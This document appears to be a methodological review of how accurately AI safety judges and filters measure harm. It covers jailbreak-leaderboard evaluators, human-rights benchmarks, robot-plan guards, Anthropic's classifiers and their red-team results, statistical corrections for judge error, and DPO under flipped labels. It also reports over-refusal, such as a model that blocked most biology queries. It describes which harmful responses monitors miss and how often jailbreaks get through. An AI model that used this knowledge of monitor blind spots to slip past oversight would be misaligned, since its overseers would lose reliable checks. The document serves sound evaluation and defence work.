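*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, ranks companies' models by how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Its automated evaluator uses three graders, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, to score how far a response complies with the request, how relevant it is, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. The evaluator flags a response only if all three scores are high enough, so one mistakenly low score is enough to make it miss a harmful response.

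To check the evaluator, five members of FAR.AI's own testing team labelled 600 responses. The evaluator had flagged 10 of the 340 that people called failed jailbreaks and missed 74 of the 260 that people called successful. Reviewers then relabelled these 84 disagreements without seeing the evaluator's verdict or the original label, and reversed 18 of the human labels. The final rates, with 95% Wilson intervals, are these:

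| Domain | False positives | Interval | False negatives | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0 of 20 (0.0%) | 0.0–16.1% | 20 of 60 (33.3%) | 22.7–45.9% |
| Chemical | 5 of 66 (7.6%) | 3.3–16.5% | 8 of 42 (19.0%) | 10.0–33.3% |
| Cyber | 0 of 92 (0.0%) | 0.0–4.0% | 5 of 44 (11.4%) | 5.0–24.0% |
| Explosives | 1 of 85 (1.2%) | 0.2–6.4% | 14 of 52 (26.9%) | 16.8–40.3% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2 of 91 (2.2%) | 0.6–7.7% | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 13.3–36.5% |
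| All | 8 of 354 (2.3%) | 1.1–4.4% | 58 of 246 (23.6%) | 18.7–29.3% |

The evaluator clearly misses more than it wrongly flags, but the differences between domains are less certain. Misses were three times as common in biology as in cyber, but chance would produce differences this large among five domains about one time in ten. False positives look more common for chemical threats (5 of 66) than elsewhere (3 of 288). The 0% false-positive rate for biology comes from only 20 responses, so the true rate there could be higher than the rate for chemical threats.

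| Model that wrote the response | False positives | Interval | False negatives | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 (0.0%) | 0.0–3.7% | none to miss | |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 (2.0%) | 0.6–7.0% | none to miss | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 1.8–11.2% | 21 of 85 (24.7%) | 16.8–34.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 0.8–10.2% | 37 of 161 (23.0%) | 17.2–30.1% |

The GPT-5.5 results show how unreliable an error rate based on a few examples can be. The first round of labels counted five successful jailbreaks for GPT-5.5, and the evaluator had missed all of them, a false-negative rate of 100% with an interval from 57% to 100%. The reviewers decided that none of the five had succeeded, so the rate could no longer be calculated.

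Timm and colleagues compare error rates across models to argue that the evaluator's misses don't affect the ranking, but only Gemini and Grok have false-negative rates to compare. Better evidence is that people found no successful jailbreaks in 100 random responses from each of the other two models. By the rule of three, fewer than about 3% of either model's responses in those runs were successful jailbreaks, however inaccurate the evaluator is. The audit did not include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer models that now lead the table.

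The 23.6% miss rate has two weaknesses. Reviewers looked only at disagreements, so their review could lower the error rates but not raise them. The sampling may matter more, because for Gemini and Grok, Timm and colleagues drew about equal numbers of responses that the evaluator had flagged and passed. The evaluator was right about 188 of the 194 flagged responses, but 58 of the 206 it passed were successful jailbreaks. If it had flagged only 20% of the responses in the runs they sampled from, the same error rates within each group would imply that it missed 54% of the jailbreaks.

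Misses also affect the leaderboard's main count. A jailbreak counts as "universal" if the evaluator marks it successful on at least 75% of the prompts in a domain. With 23.6% of successes missed, a jailbreak that worked every time would score 76%, just above the threshold. At biology's miss rate, it would score 67% and fail. Biology is the only domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the evaluator's misses may be part of the reason. Passing is still possible, since FAR.AI's testers found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

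### Judges that miss human-rights violations

For *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots 1,124 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two of the researchers labelled the answers as aligned with the Declaration, partially aligned or misaligned. Four AI judges then classified the clear cases, 1,098 misaligned and 2,258 aligned, first with a brief prompt and later with fuller instructions and four worked examples.

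| Judge | Missed violations, brief prompt | False alarms, brief prompt | Missed violations, with examples | False alarms, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.5% | 11.9% | 11.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% | 9.9% | 18.8% | 6.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 24.8% | 5.9% | 23.5% | 6.0% |
| Fanar | 68.5% | 1.1% | 54.8% | 2.7% |

Fanar, a Qatari model, missed 278 of 406 violations with the brief prompt and raised 19 false alarms on 1,772 acceptable answers. GPT-4o-mini has about equal rates of missed violations and false alarms, and when given examples it misses slightly more often than it raises false alarms. Raad and colleagues describe it as the exception because its false alarms always outnumbered its missed violations, but that compares counts, and there were twice as many acceptable answers as violations.

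Fanar's figures also leave out refusals. Its provider's safety filter blocked 63% of the violations and 22% of the acceptable answers. A system that treated a blocked request as a flag would miss only 25% of the violations but would wrongly flag 22% of the acceptable answers. Anyone who publishes an error rate for an AI judge should therefore explain how they counted refusals.

The rates would probably be worse on a full range of answers, because the test excluded 711 partially aligned ones. When Raad and colleagues ran the judges on these separately, GPT-4o-mini labeled 62% of them misaligned and Fanar labeled 9%. The reference labels also have some error. When the two annotators each checked a sample of the other's work, they agreed on 82% of 270 answers.

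### Graders that never use a label

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found a kind of error that overall agreement can hide. Eight models labeled the same 900 responses to harmful requests as "refuse", "evasive", "comply" or "gibberish". The reference label for each response was the majority vote from three gradings by another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the labels from the reference and two of the other graders.

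| Grader | Refuse | Evasive | Comply | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 0 |

Llama 3.1 8B matched the reference on 78.0% of responses, but labelling every response "refuse" would have matched 71.6%. Llama never used the label "comply". Of the 128 responses labelled compliant in the reference, it labelled 96 evasive and 32 refusals. An evaluation that used Llama's labels and counted only "comply" as a failure would have given the tested model a perfect score.

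Two other small models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, had a milder form of the same problem. Bin Safi suggests they respond to surface signs of evasion, such as disclaimers, even when the answer contains the harmful detail. The study didn't test that explanation directly. It also didn't test a safe/unsafe rubric or models trained for safety classification, so the finding may not extend to them.

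The reference judge probably misses some compliance too. Four volunteers labelled a sample of the responses under slightly different guidelines and judged that 28.2% complied, compared with 14.9% for the reference judge on the same items. After weighting, the sample gives only as much information as 33 random labels, so the 28.2% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each grader used each label, which takes almost no work and would have revealed the zero immediately.

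### PlanGuard's check of its training labels

AI judges also label training data, and a classifier trained on those labels can learn the judges' mistakes. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that checks a robot's whole plan before the robot acts on it. A plan can be dangerous even if each step looks harmless, as when a robot turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside it. Three AI judges labelled 13,692 training plans as safe or unsafe by majority vote.

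Three experts then labelled a random 1% of the plans without seeing the judges' outputs. The judges' vote matched the experts' consensus on 96.0% of these plans. Its F1 was 95.65%, higher than the individual judges' 89.89% to 91.67%.

The paper doesn't give the number of plans in the sample, but a 1% sample of the 13,692 would be 137 plans, with five or six errors. The 95% interval for the error rate then runs from about 2% to 9%, or roughly 250 to 1,200 wrong labels in the training set. The sample may also be unrepresentative. An F1 of 95.65% with errors on 4% of plans is possible only if 44% to 48% of the sampled plans were unsafe, whereas the vote labelled 59% of the training set unsafe. A random sample of this size would seldom differ by that much.

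Along with each plan, the judges also saw a safety precaution written when the task was created. This was meant to stop them overlooking the risk. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 assessed the separate test plans from only the image, the instruction and the plan, and each got about 80% right. The 96.0% is therefore good evidence about these training labels, but not about how well AI judges assess robot plans in general.

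### The same classifier on different material

Chen and colleagues also tested two general safety filters, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, on 500 of the test plans, half of them unsafe. The published scores imply that Llama Guard 4 missed 84% of the unsafe plans and wrongly flagged 6% of the safe ones, while Qwen3Guard missed 83% and wrongly flagged 4%. Both filters were built to find harmful content in what people and chatbots write, and a plan can be dangerous without containing any, such as one that would start a kitchen fire.

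A classifier's false positive rate can differ between stages of the same robot's processing. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.68% of safe tasks at the perception stage and 18.39% at the planning stage. The rate for EMBGuard, a filter designed for robots, rose from 18.06% to 26.76%. This is probably because detailed plans contain many action verbs that sound risky out of context.

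Changes like this can distort a comparison between two systems. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studied whether giving AI agents a memory of past tasks makes them less safe, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. A person checked 855 pairs of responses, each with one response written with memory and one without.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's false-positive rate | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 112 of 678 (16.5%) |
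| Judge's false-negative rate | 4 of 83 (4.8%) | 2 of 177 (1.1%) |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| Unsafe according to the person | 9.7% | 20.7% |

Memory raised the share of unsafe responses by 20 percentage points according to the AI judge but only 11 according to the person. The judge's errors were mostly false alarms, the opposite of the leaderboard's pattern, so nobody can assume in advance which way an AI judge is biased.

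Published error rates sometimes obscure whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with two safety experts on 270 responses and reported a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%. Both rates are fractions of all 270 responses, not of the unsafe and safe responses separately. The published precision of 94.4% implies that about 194 responses were unsafe, so the judge missed 26 of 194 (13%) and wrongly flagged 10 of 76 (also 13%). These corrected rates don't support the paper's comment that the judge "is rarely too strict".

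*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that AI judges do only slightly better than chance when they assess responses to jailbreak attempts. The study collected 6,642 human labels and found that accuracy varied with the attacked model, the type of attack and the subject. But people labelled only responses that one judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. The study then balanced these so that half were truly harmful, and tested four other judges on them. A judge that made the same mistakes as StrongREJECT would flag everything and score 50%, even if it recognised ordinary refusals very well. The result shows that judges often share false alarms, but reviewing only flagged responses can't measure their accuracy on all responses.

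The reliability of AI judges also varies by subject outside jailbreak tests. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges less consistent on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on explicit violence, but it did not compare their judgments with reference labels. Across the 35,508 responses in *Who Judges the Judges?*, judges disagreed most with reference labels in the catch-all "other" category, followed by sexual and vulgar content.

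### What a refusal rate measures

Companies rarely publish error rates for the classifiers they run on real users, but Anthropic has published refusal rates for the ones that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a rate of 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports 0.05% for the next version, measured over a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in "shadow" mode, where a classifier records its verdicts without acting on them.

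The share of traffic that a classifier flags depends on the base rate $\pi$ as well as on its accuracy:

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times (1-\text{specificity}).$$

Suppose 100 of a million queries are harmful and a classifier flags 500. Its flag rate is 0.05% whether those 500 include all of the harmful queries or none.

| Harmful queries caught | False alarms | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
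|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 0.040% | 0% |
| 50 | 450 | 0.045% | 50% |
| 0 | 500 | 0.050% | 100% |

A low flag rate therefore guarantees a low false-positive rate, since false alarms can't outnumber flags. But it gives almost no information about misses unless harmful queries outnumber flags. If 2,000 of the million queries were harmful, 500 flags could catch at most a quarter of them.

The 0.38% is the increase in refusals when the classifiers were switched on. Unlike a flag rate, it leaves out flagged requests that Claude would have refused anyway. Anthropic measured it on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the increase was not statistically significant.

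Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the newer system's 0.05% refusal rate as refusals "on harmless queries" and as an 87% drop from the original system. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which would include any harmful ones. They also ran a last-generation system on production traffic, and it refused 0.073% of queries, so the newer system's rate is about a third lower.

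Flag rates also depend on the policy. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten policy and a retrained classifier cut these diversions by about 85%. The company says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but gives no miss rate for either version.

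Even the flag rate changes from one source of ordinary conversations to another. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on Anthropic's traffic the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

### Estimating the misses

Developers estimate misses mainly by attacking their own systems. For the 2025 classifiers, Anthropic generated 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Without the classifiers, 86% of them worked on Claude, and with the classifiers 4.4% did, so the classifiers missed about 5% of the attacks that got past the model. That rate applies to the attacks Anthropic thought to generate, and people who want to get past a classifier will look for others.

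Cunningham and colleagues used a less artificial test of about 7,000 exchanges written by people they had recruited to attack the system, excluding anyone whose exchanges had been used in training. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against their best probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. But an AI grader decided which responses were harmful, and the true figure would be higher if it missed harmful responses as often as the leaderboard's evaluator did.

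In open-ended testing, experts spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the 2026 system and found one serious vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous system. These rates, 0.005 and 0.019 per thousand attempts, are not false-negative rates, because the denominator includes every failed experiment. The improvement is uncertain because, at the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The payments and questions also changed between some rounds of testing.

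Measuring what a classifier misses in ordinary use requires sampling the traffic it didn't flag. FAR.AI's sample of 200 random responses from Claude and GPT is a small example, since the evaluator had passed 198 of them, but they were responses to jailbreak attempts. Harm is much rarer in ordinary traffic. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the classifier missed half of the harmful ones, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 unflagged queries to find one miss.

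Sampling by risk score would reduce the number of queries reviewers need to read. In Anthropic's 2026 system, a probe that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier, which clears nearly all of what it receives. If nine tenths of the misses were among those cleared queries, reviewers would find one miss in about every 1,200 they read. They would still need to label some of the other 94.5% of traffic.

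## What can be done with a measured error rate?

A developer can use a measured error rate to correct a count of unsafe items, adjust training to allow for wrong labels, or decide which labels, rules or raters need attention. A rough rate is enough to decide what needs attention, but correcting counts or adjusting training can go badly wrong if the rate is off by only a few percentage points.

### Correcting a count

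Suppose a classifier flags 8% of a company's messages as unsafe. Some flags are false alarms and some unsafe messages got through, so the true share could be higher or lower than 8%. With base rate $\pi$, sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $q$, the flag rate is

$$f = \pi s + (1-\pi)q,$$

and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{f-q}{s-q} = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{J},$$

where $J$ is Youden's J. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

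If a classifier flags 8% of messages and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the true share of unsafe messages is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or 3.5%, and about three flags in five are false alarms. If the specificity is really 93%, the true share is 0.01/0.83, or 1.2%. Two points of specificity make this much difference because false alarms come from safe messages, which make up nearly all of the traffic. With specificity at 95%, lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 3.5% to 4%. At a specificity of 92% the estimate is zero, and below that it is negative, which usually means that the reference set was too small or didn't resemble this traffic.

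This classifier's misses and false alarms balance when a third of the messages are unsafe. Its raw flag rate overstates the share of unsafe messages below that point and understates it above.

### What the correction costs in precision

Dividing by $J$ magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of one point becomes 1.2 points when $J$ is 0.85, two points when it is 0.5 and ten points when it is 0.1. The variance grows with the square of this factor, $1/J^2$.

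Developers usually know $s$ and $q$ only from a reference set, which adds uncertainty of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate as

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{q(1-q)}{m_{\text{safe}}} + \pi^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_{\text{unsafe}}}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of items the classifier labelled, and $m_{\text{safe}}$ and $m_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the numbers of reference items in each class. Running the classifier on more messages shrinks the term with $n$ but does nothing to the other two.

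Suppose the 8% comes from 10,000 messages and the reference set has 200 safe and 200 unsafe items. The standard error of the corrected share is then 1.8 points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the false-positive rate. An interval that ignored sampling error in the reference set would run from 2.9% to 4.2%. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend includes that error and, to cope with small samples, adds one imaginary correct label and one imaginary wrong label to each class. It runs from 0% to 6.5%. In their simulations of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, such intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw judge score almost never did.

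The two classes contribute unequally to the uncertainty, so an even split of the reference labels is wasteful. The rule that Lee and colleagues derive is

$$\frac{m_{\text{safe}}}{m_{\text{unsafe}}} \approx \frac{1-f}{f}\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-s}}.$$

In the example, the ratio is about 8, so 400 labels divide into 356 safe items and 44 unsafe ones, and the standard error falls to 1.4 points. The rule is an approximation for judges that rarely err. The exact optimum here is 381 safe items and 19 unsafe ones, but it lowers the standard error only to 1.3 points. A team that also wants to know how many harms the classifier misses should include more unsafe items, because with 44, the standard error of the sensitivity is 4.5 points.

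People could also use those 400 labels on a random sample of messages, without the classifier. That would estimate the unsafe share with a standard error of 0.92 points, lower than for any split above. Lee and colleagues found that when sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the correction is better than direct labelling only if the true share is between 17% and 83%. When both are below about 85%, it is never better. They tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Harms on a real service are usually much rarer than 17%, so a filter would need very high specificity for its corrected count to be better than an estimate from a random sample labelled by people.

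### Combining judge labels with a human sample

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the judge label every message and people label a random sample. The estimate is the share of all messages that the judge flags as unsafe, minus the amount by which the judge's share exceeds the people's share in the sample. If the judge flags 8% of all messages and 9% of the sample, and people flag 4% of the sample, the estimate is 8 − (9 − 4), or 3%. The method never divides by $J$, so it avoids the very large errors that this division can cause when the judge is poor.

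A later version adds a tuning factor. It starts from the human share $h$ in the sample and adjusts it by a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the judge's overall flag rate and its flag rate in the sample:

$$\hat\pi = h + \lambda\,(f_{\text{all}} - f_{\text{sample}}).$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow people's. For the classifier above it is about 0.38, which gives an estimate of 3.6%.

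Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods for binary labels. They proved that with large samples the tuned version is as precise as any method can be with these data, that the original version is less precise, and that Rogan–Gladen is the least precise of the three. Putting the example into their formulas, with 400 random human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a true share of 3.5%, gives these standard errors:

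| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.34 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.15 points |
| Human labels alone | 0.92 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.76 points |

Two of the methods do worse than ignoring the classifier, because the classifier errs on about 5% of messages and only 3.5% are unsafe. The tuned version is as precise as about 590 human labels, so the classifier's 10,000 labels improved precision as much as about 190 more human labels would have.

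Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated a random tenth of the votes as the human sample and repeated the split 1,000 times. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method, 35 to 44 with the original and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. A textbook interval from the human sample alone, which was only 41 to 49 votes per comparison, would be about 25 points wide, narrower than any of these. The judges, whose $J$ was between 0.14 and 0.46, therefore seem to have added nothing useful.

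Rogan–Gladen has the advantage of still working when the base rate differs between the reference set and the traffic. Suppose the reference set is half safe and half unsafe, as many are. The judge flags 47.5% of it and people call 50% unsafe, so prediction-powered inference would add 2.5 points to the flag rate and report 10.5% instead of 3.5%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 3.5%, because $s$ and $q$ don't depend on the base rate. If the team drew its unbalanced reference set from the traffic itself and recorded each item's chance of selection, it can correct prediction-powered inference by weighting the items. If the reference set is fixed and came from elsewhere, Rogan–Gladen is the only choice, and its accuracy depends on whether $s$ and $q$ are the same in the reference set and the traffic.

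### Borrowing error rates from another model's outputs

Teams that compare two chatbots would like to measure the judge's error rates on one and reuse them for the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a university-level exam benchmark. Mistral Large judged whether each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, led to the correct option. The answer key gave each model's true accuracy.

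On the biology questions, the judge's $J$ was 0.094 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.382 for Qwen 2.5's. It rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers and about 1% of Qwen 2.5's. Gemma 3's actual accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's.

| Method | Gemma 3's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen 2.5's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
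| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With borrowed error rates, the correction produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. The raw labels had already reversed the comparison, and the correction enlarged the error. When two models share $s$ and $q$, the false-positive rates cancel and the estimated difference is the raw difference divided by $J$, so the correction can enlarge a difference with the wrong sign but never fix the sign. Here, the raw difference of −12.7 became −12.7/0.382, or about −33.

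Even the best method's interval, which starts at 5.9, missed the true value. When $J$ is near zero, the tuned method relies almost entirely on the human-labelled questions, and in this split those probably happened to favour Gemma 3 more than the remaining questions did. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had $J$ values of 0.181 and 0.528 on the two models, and the shared correction gave −21.8 points.

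For a single model, Fiedler derives how far a borrowed correction will be off. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity on model A's outputs differ from those on model B's by $\Delta s$ and $\Delta c$, then using B's rates for A gives an error of

$$\frac{\pi_A\,\Delta s - (1-\pi_A)\,\Delta c}{J_B}.$$

When harms are rare, most of the error in the estimate comes from the specificity term. If 5% of A's answers are unsafe, $J_B$ is 0.85 and the judge's specificity is two points lower on A than on B, the estimate for A will be 7.2% instead of 5%.

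Similarly, the judge of agents with and without memory raised far more false alarms on the responses written with memory. Applying the no-memory error rates to both conditions gives a 22-point rise in unsafe responses. The judge's raw labels gave a rise of 20 points and the human checker's gave 11, so this correction would have made the estimate worse.

Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and $J$ for each model, along with the difference in $J$, all with intervals. A difference clearly away from zero rules out using one shared correction for both models, but a difference that could be zero doesn't make sharing safe. On the mathematics questions, the judge's $J$ was 0.397 for one model and 0.516 for the other, and the interval for the difference included zero. The two models were practically tied (+0.3 points), yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by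 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

### When only bounds are available

If a team knows only a range for each of a judge's error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a range for the true share. For the 8% flag rate, a sensitivity between 85% and 95% and a specificity between 93% and 97% put the true share between 1.1% and 6.1%.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, build such bounds into the estimate. They find the unsafe share, sensitivity and false-positive rate that make the observed human and judge labels most probable, allowing only error rates inside the bounds. They calculate the bounds from the same human labels, not from outside knowledge, as the range that holds each error rate with 75% probability. The bounds are therefore loose when there are few labels and tighten as more are added.

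The method was tested on responses from a small chatbot, Alpaca-7B, to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with a Llama model as judge. Its mean squared error was about 9% lower than the best alternatives. Fitting separate error rates to groups of items with similar judge confidence cut mean squared error by more than 30% when human labels were scarce. The gain comes from accepting a little bias for less variance. If the bounds are wrong, that bias doesn't shrink as the data grow, and with enough labels the unconstrained method becomes more accurate. The false-positive bound needs the most care, because the formula implies that when 5% of responses are unsafe, an error in the assumed false-positive rate shifts the estimate 19 times as far as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. The theory also treats the bounds as fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover using the same human labels both to set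 the bounds and to compute the estimate.

### Allowing for flips in training

Many developers train chatbots on preference pairs by direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot itself. For each pair, let $m$ be the model's margin, a measure of how much more training has raised the probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. The loss is

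$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}),$$

which falls as the margin grows. If the label is flipped, training widens the margin in favour of the worse response.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for this when every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. Their loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

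where $\ell(-m)$ is the loss the pair would have if its label were reversed. Averaged over the two possibilities, a correct label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a flipped one with probability $\varepsilon$, the reversed terms cancel and what remains is the loss on clean labels.

The denominator is Youden's J again, since a rater who flips a share $\varepsilon$ of labels has a sensitivity and specificity of $1-\varepsilon$. The resemblance goes further. If a share $g$ of the labels for some kind of pair favour one response, minimising this loss makes the model's own probability for that response

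$$\frac{g-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

which is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to a comparison. The correction undoes the dilution that random flips cause.

Estimates of the label error rate in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset range from 5.4% to 39%, largely because the researchers formatted the data differently. Here is what would happen if a developer used each rate in the loss, for pairs where 80% of labels favour one response.

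| Assumed flip rate | $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ | Model's target probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 80% |
| 5.4% | 1.1 | 84% |
| 25% | 2.0 | 110% |
| 39% | 4.5 | 186% |

A target above 100% is impossible to reach. The loss then has no minimum, and training keeps widening the margin until something else stops it. An assumed rate that is too high therefore makes the model overconfident, and one that is too low leaves some of the dilution in place. The factor itself scales the whole loss equally and doesn't move its minimum. It does appear in the paper's bound on the trained model's error, which for a simplified linear model is proportional to

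$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

for $d$ parameters and $n$ pairs. Matching the bound for clean labels would take about 1.3 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 5.4% and about 20 times as many at 39%.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the developer knows the error rate $\varepsilon$. In practice, they train with several values and keep the one that performs best in cross-validation, which may not be the true rate.

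An older method, conservative DPO, adds the reversed loss where the robust version subtracts it:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

This pulls the target towards 50%, to 77% at an error rate of 5.4% and 57% at 39%. It doesn't remove the effect of the flipped labels, but badly overestimating the rate only makes the model underconfident.

The same construction works for training a filter on safe/unsafe labels. For the labeller with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, an example labelled unsafe gets the loss $(0.95\,\ell_{\text{unsafe}} - 0.10\,\ell_{\text{safe}})/0.85$, and one labelled safe gets $(0.90\,\ell_{\text{safe}} - 0.05\,\ell_{\text{unsafe}})/0.85$.

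### How much flipped labels hurt

The most quoted figure comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). Later papers repeat it as "10% more flipped labels, 30% worse alignment", usually without its condition.

The three Google researchers trained a large reward model and used its scores as the ground truth. A much smaller language model, with 770 million parameters, wrote pairs of summaries or chat replies, and a program labelled the pairs, flipping 5% to 50% of the labels. The researchers then trained the small model on these labels with DPO and measured how often its outputs beat those it wrote before training. Below a flip rate of 30%, raising the rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Losses of 20 to 30 points appeared only above a flip rate of 40%. Training still helped at 45%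 but did harm at 50%, where the labels are random.

The $1-2\varepsilon$ factor roughly predicts this shape. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% shrinks the signal from 0.8 to 0.6, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes the remaining 0.2. A team with a measured flip rate of 15% can probably tolerate it, but a team at 40% should worry about every percentage point.

Gao and colleagues also found that discarding the pairs with the least certain labels helped for some kinds of noise, but stronger regularisation, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, generally didn't. They compared purely random flips, flips that were more common on close pairs, and flips from an inaccurate reward model, and all three did about the same damage at the same flip rate. However, none of them reverses one recognisable type of pair every time, as a rater with a systematic misunderstanding would.

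### Flips that depend on the example

Xu and colleagues, whose two-stage model of flips appeared earlier, tested that harder case. They scored each pair on features such as response length and reversed the label of every pair whose score passed a threshold. Then they trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a variant of Anthropic's preference data with a wide gap between chosen and rejected responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won against its starting version, as judged by another language model.

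| Pairs reversed | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO, one flip rate | Separate flip rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | 77 | 89 |
| 10% | 34 | 83 | 89 |
| 20% | 30 | 54 | 83 |
| 40% | 27 | 54 | 79 |

Reversing 10% of the pairs in this systematic way cost ordinary DPO 53 points, far more than the random flips in the 2024 study did. A single corrected rate helped at 10% but not enough at 20%. The method in the last column replaces $\varepsilon$ with a probability $\varepsilon_x$ that a small auxiliary model predicts for each pair, and uses the loss

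$$-\log\bigl[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\bigr],$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the chosen response. A pair with $\varepsilon_x$ of 50% has no effect on training, and a pair above 50% trains the model in the opposite direction to its label.

The test favours this method because the flips followed a rule based on measurable features, including length, and the auxiliary model was given the length features. Real misunderstandings may have nothing to do with length. The win rates are also erratic. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO won 60% of comparisons with 10% of pairs reversed and 64% with 40% reversed. With no artificial flips, the new method's win rate there was no better than ordinary DPO's (66.9% against 67.0%), although it predicted held-out preferences more accurately. It is still unclear whether the method corrects the errors human raters make.

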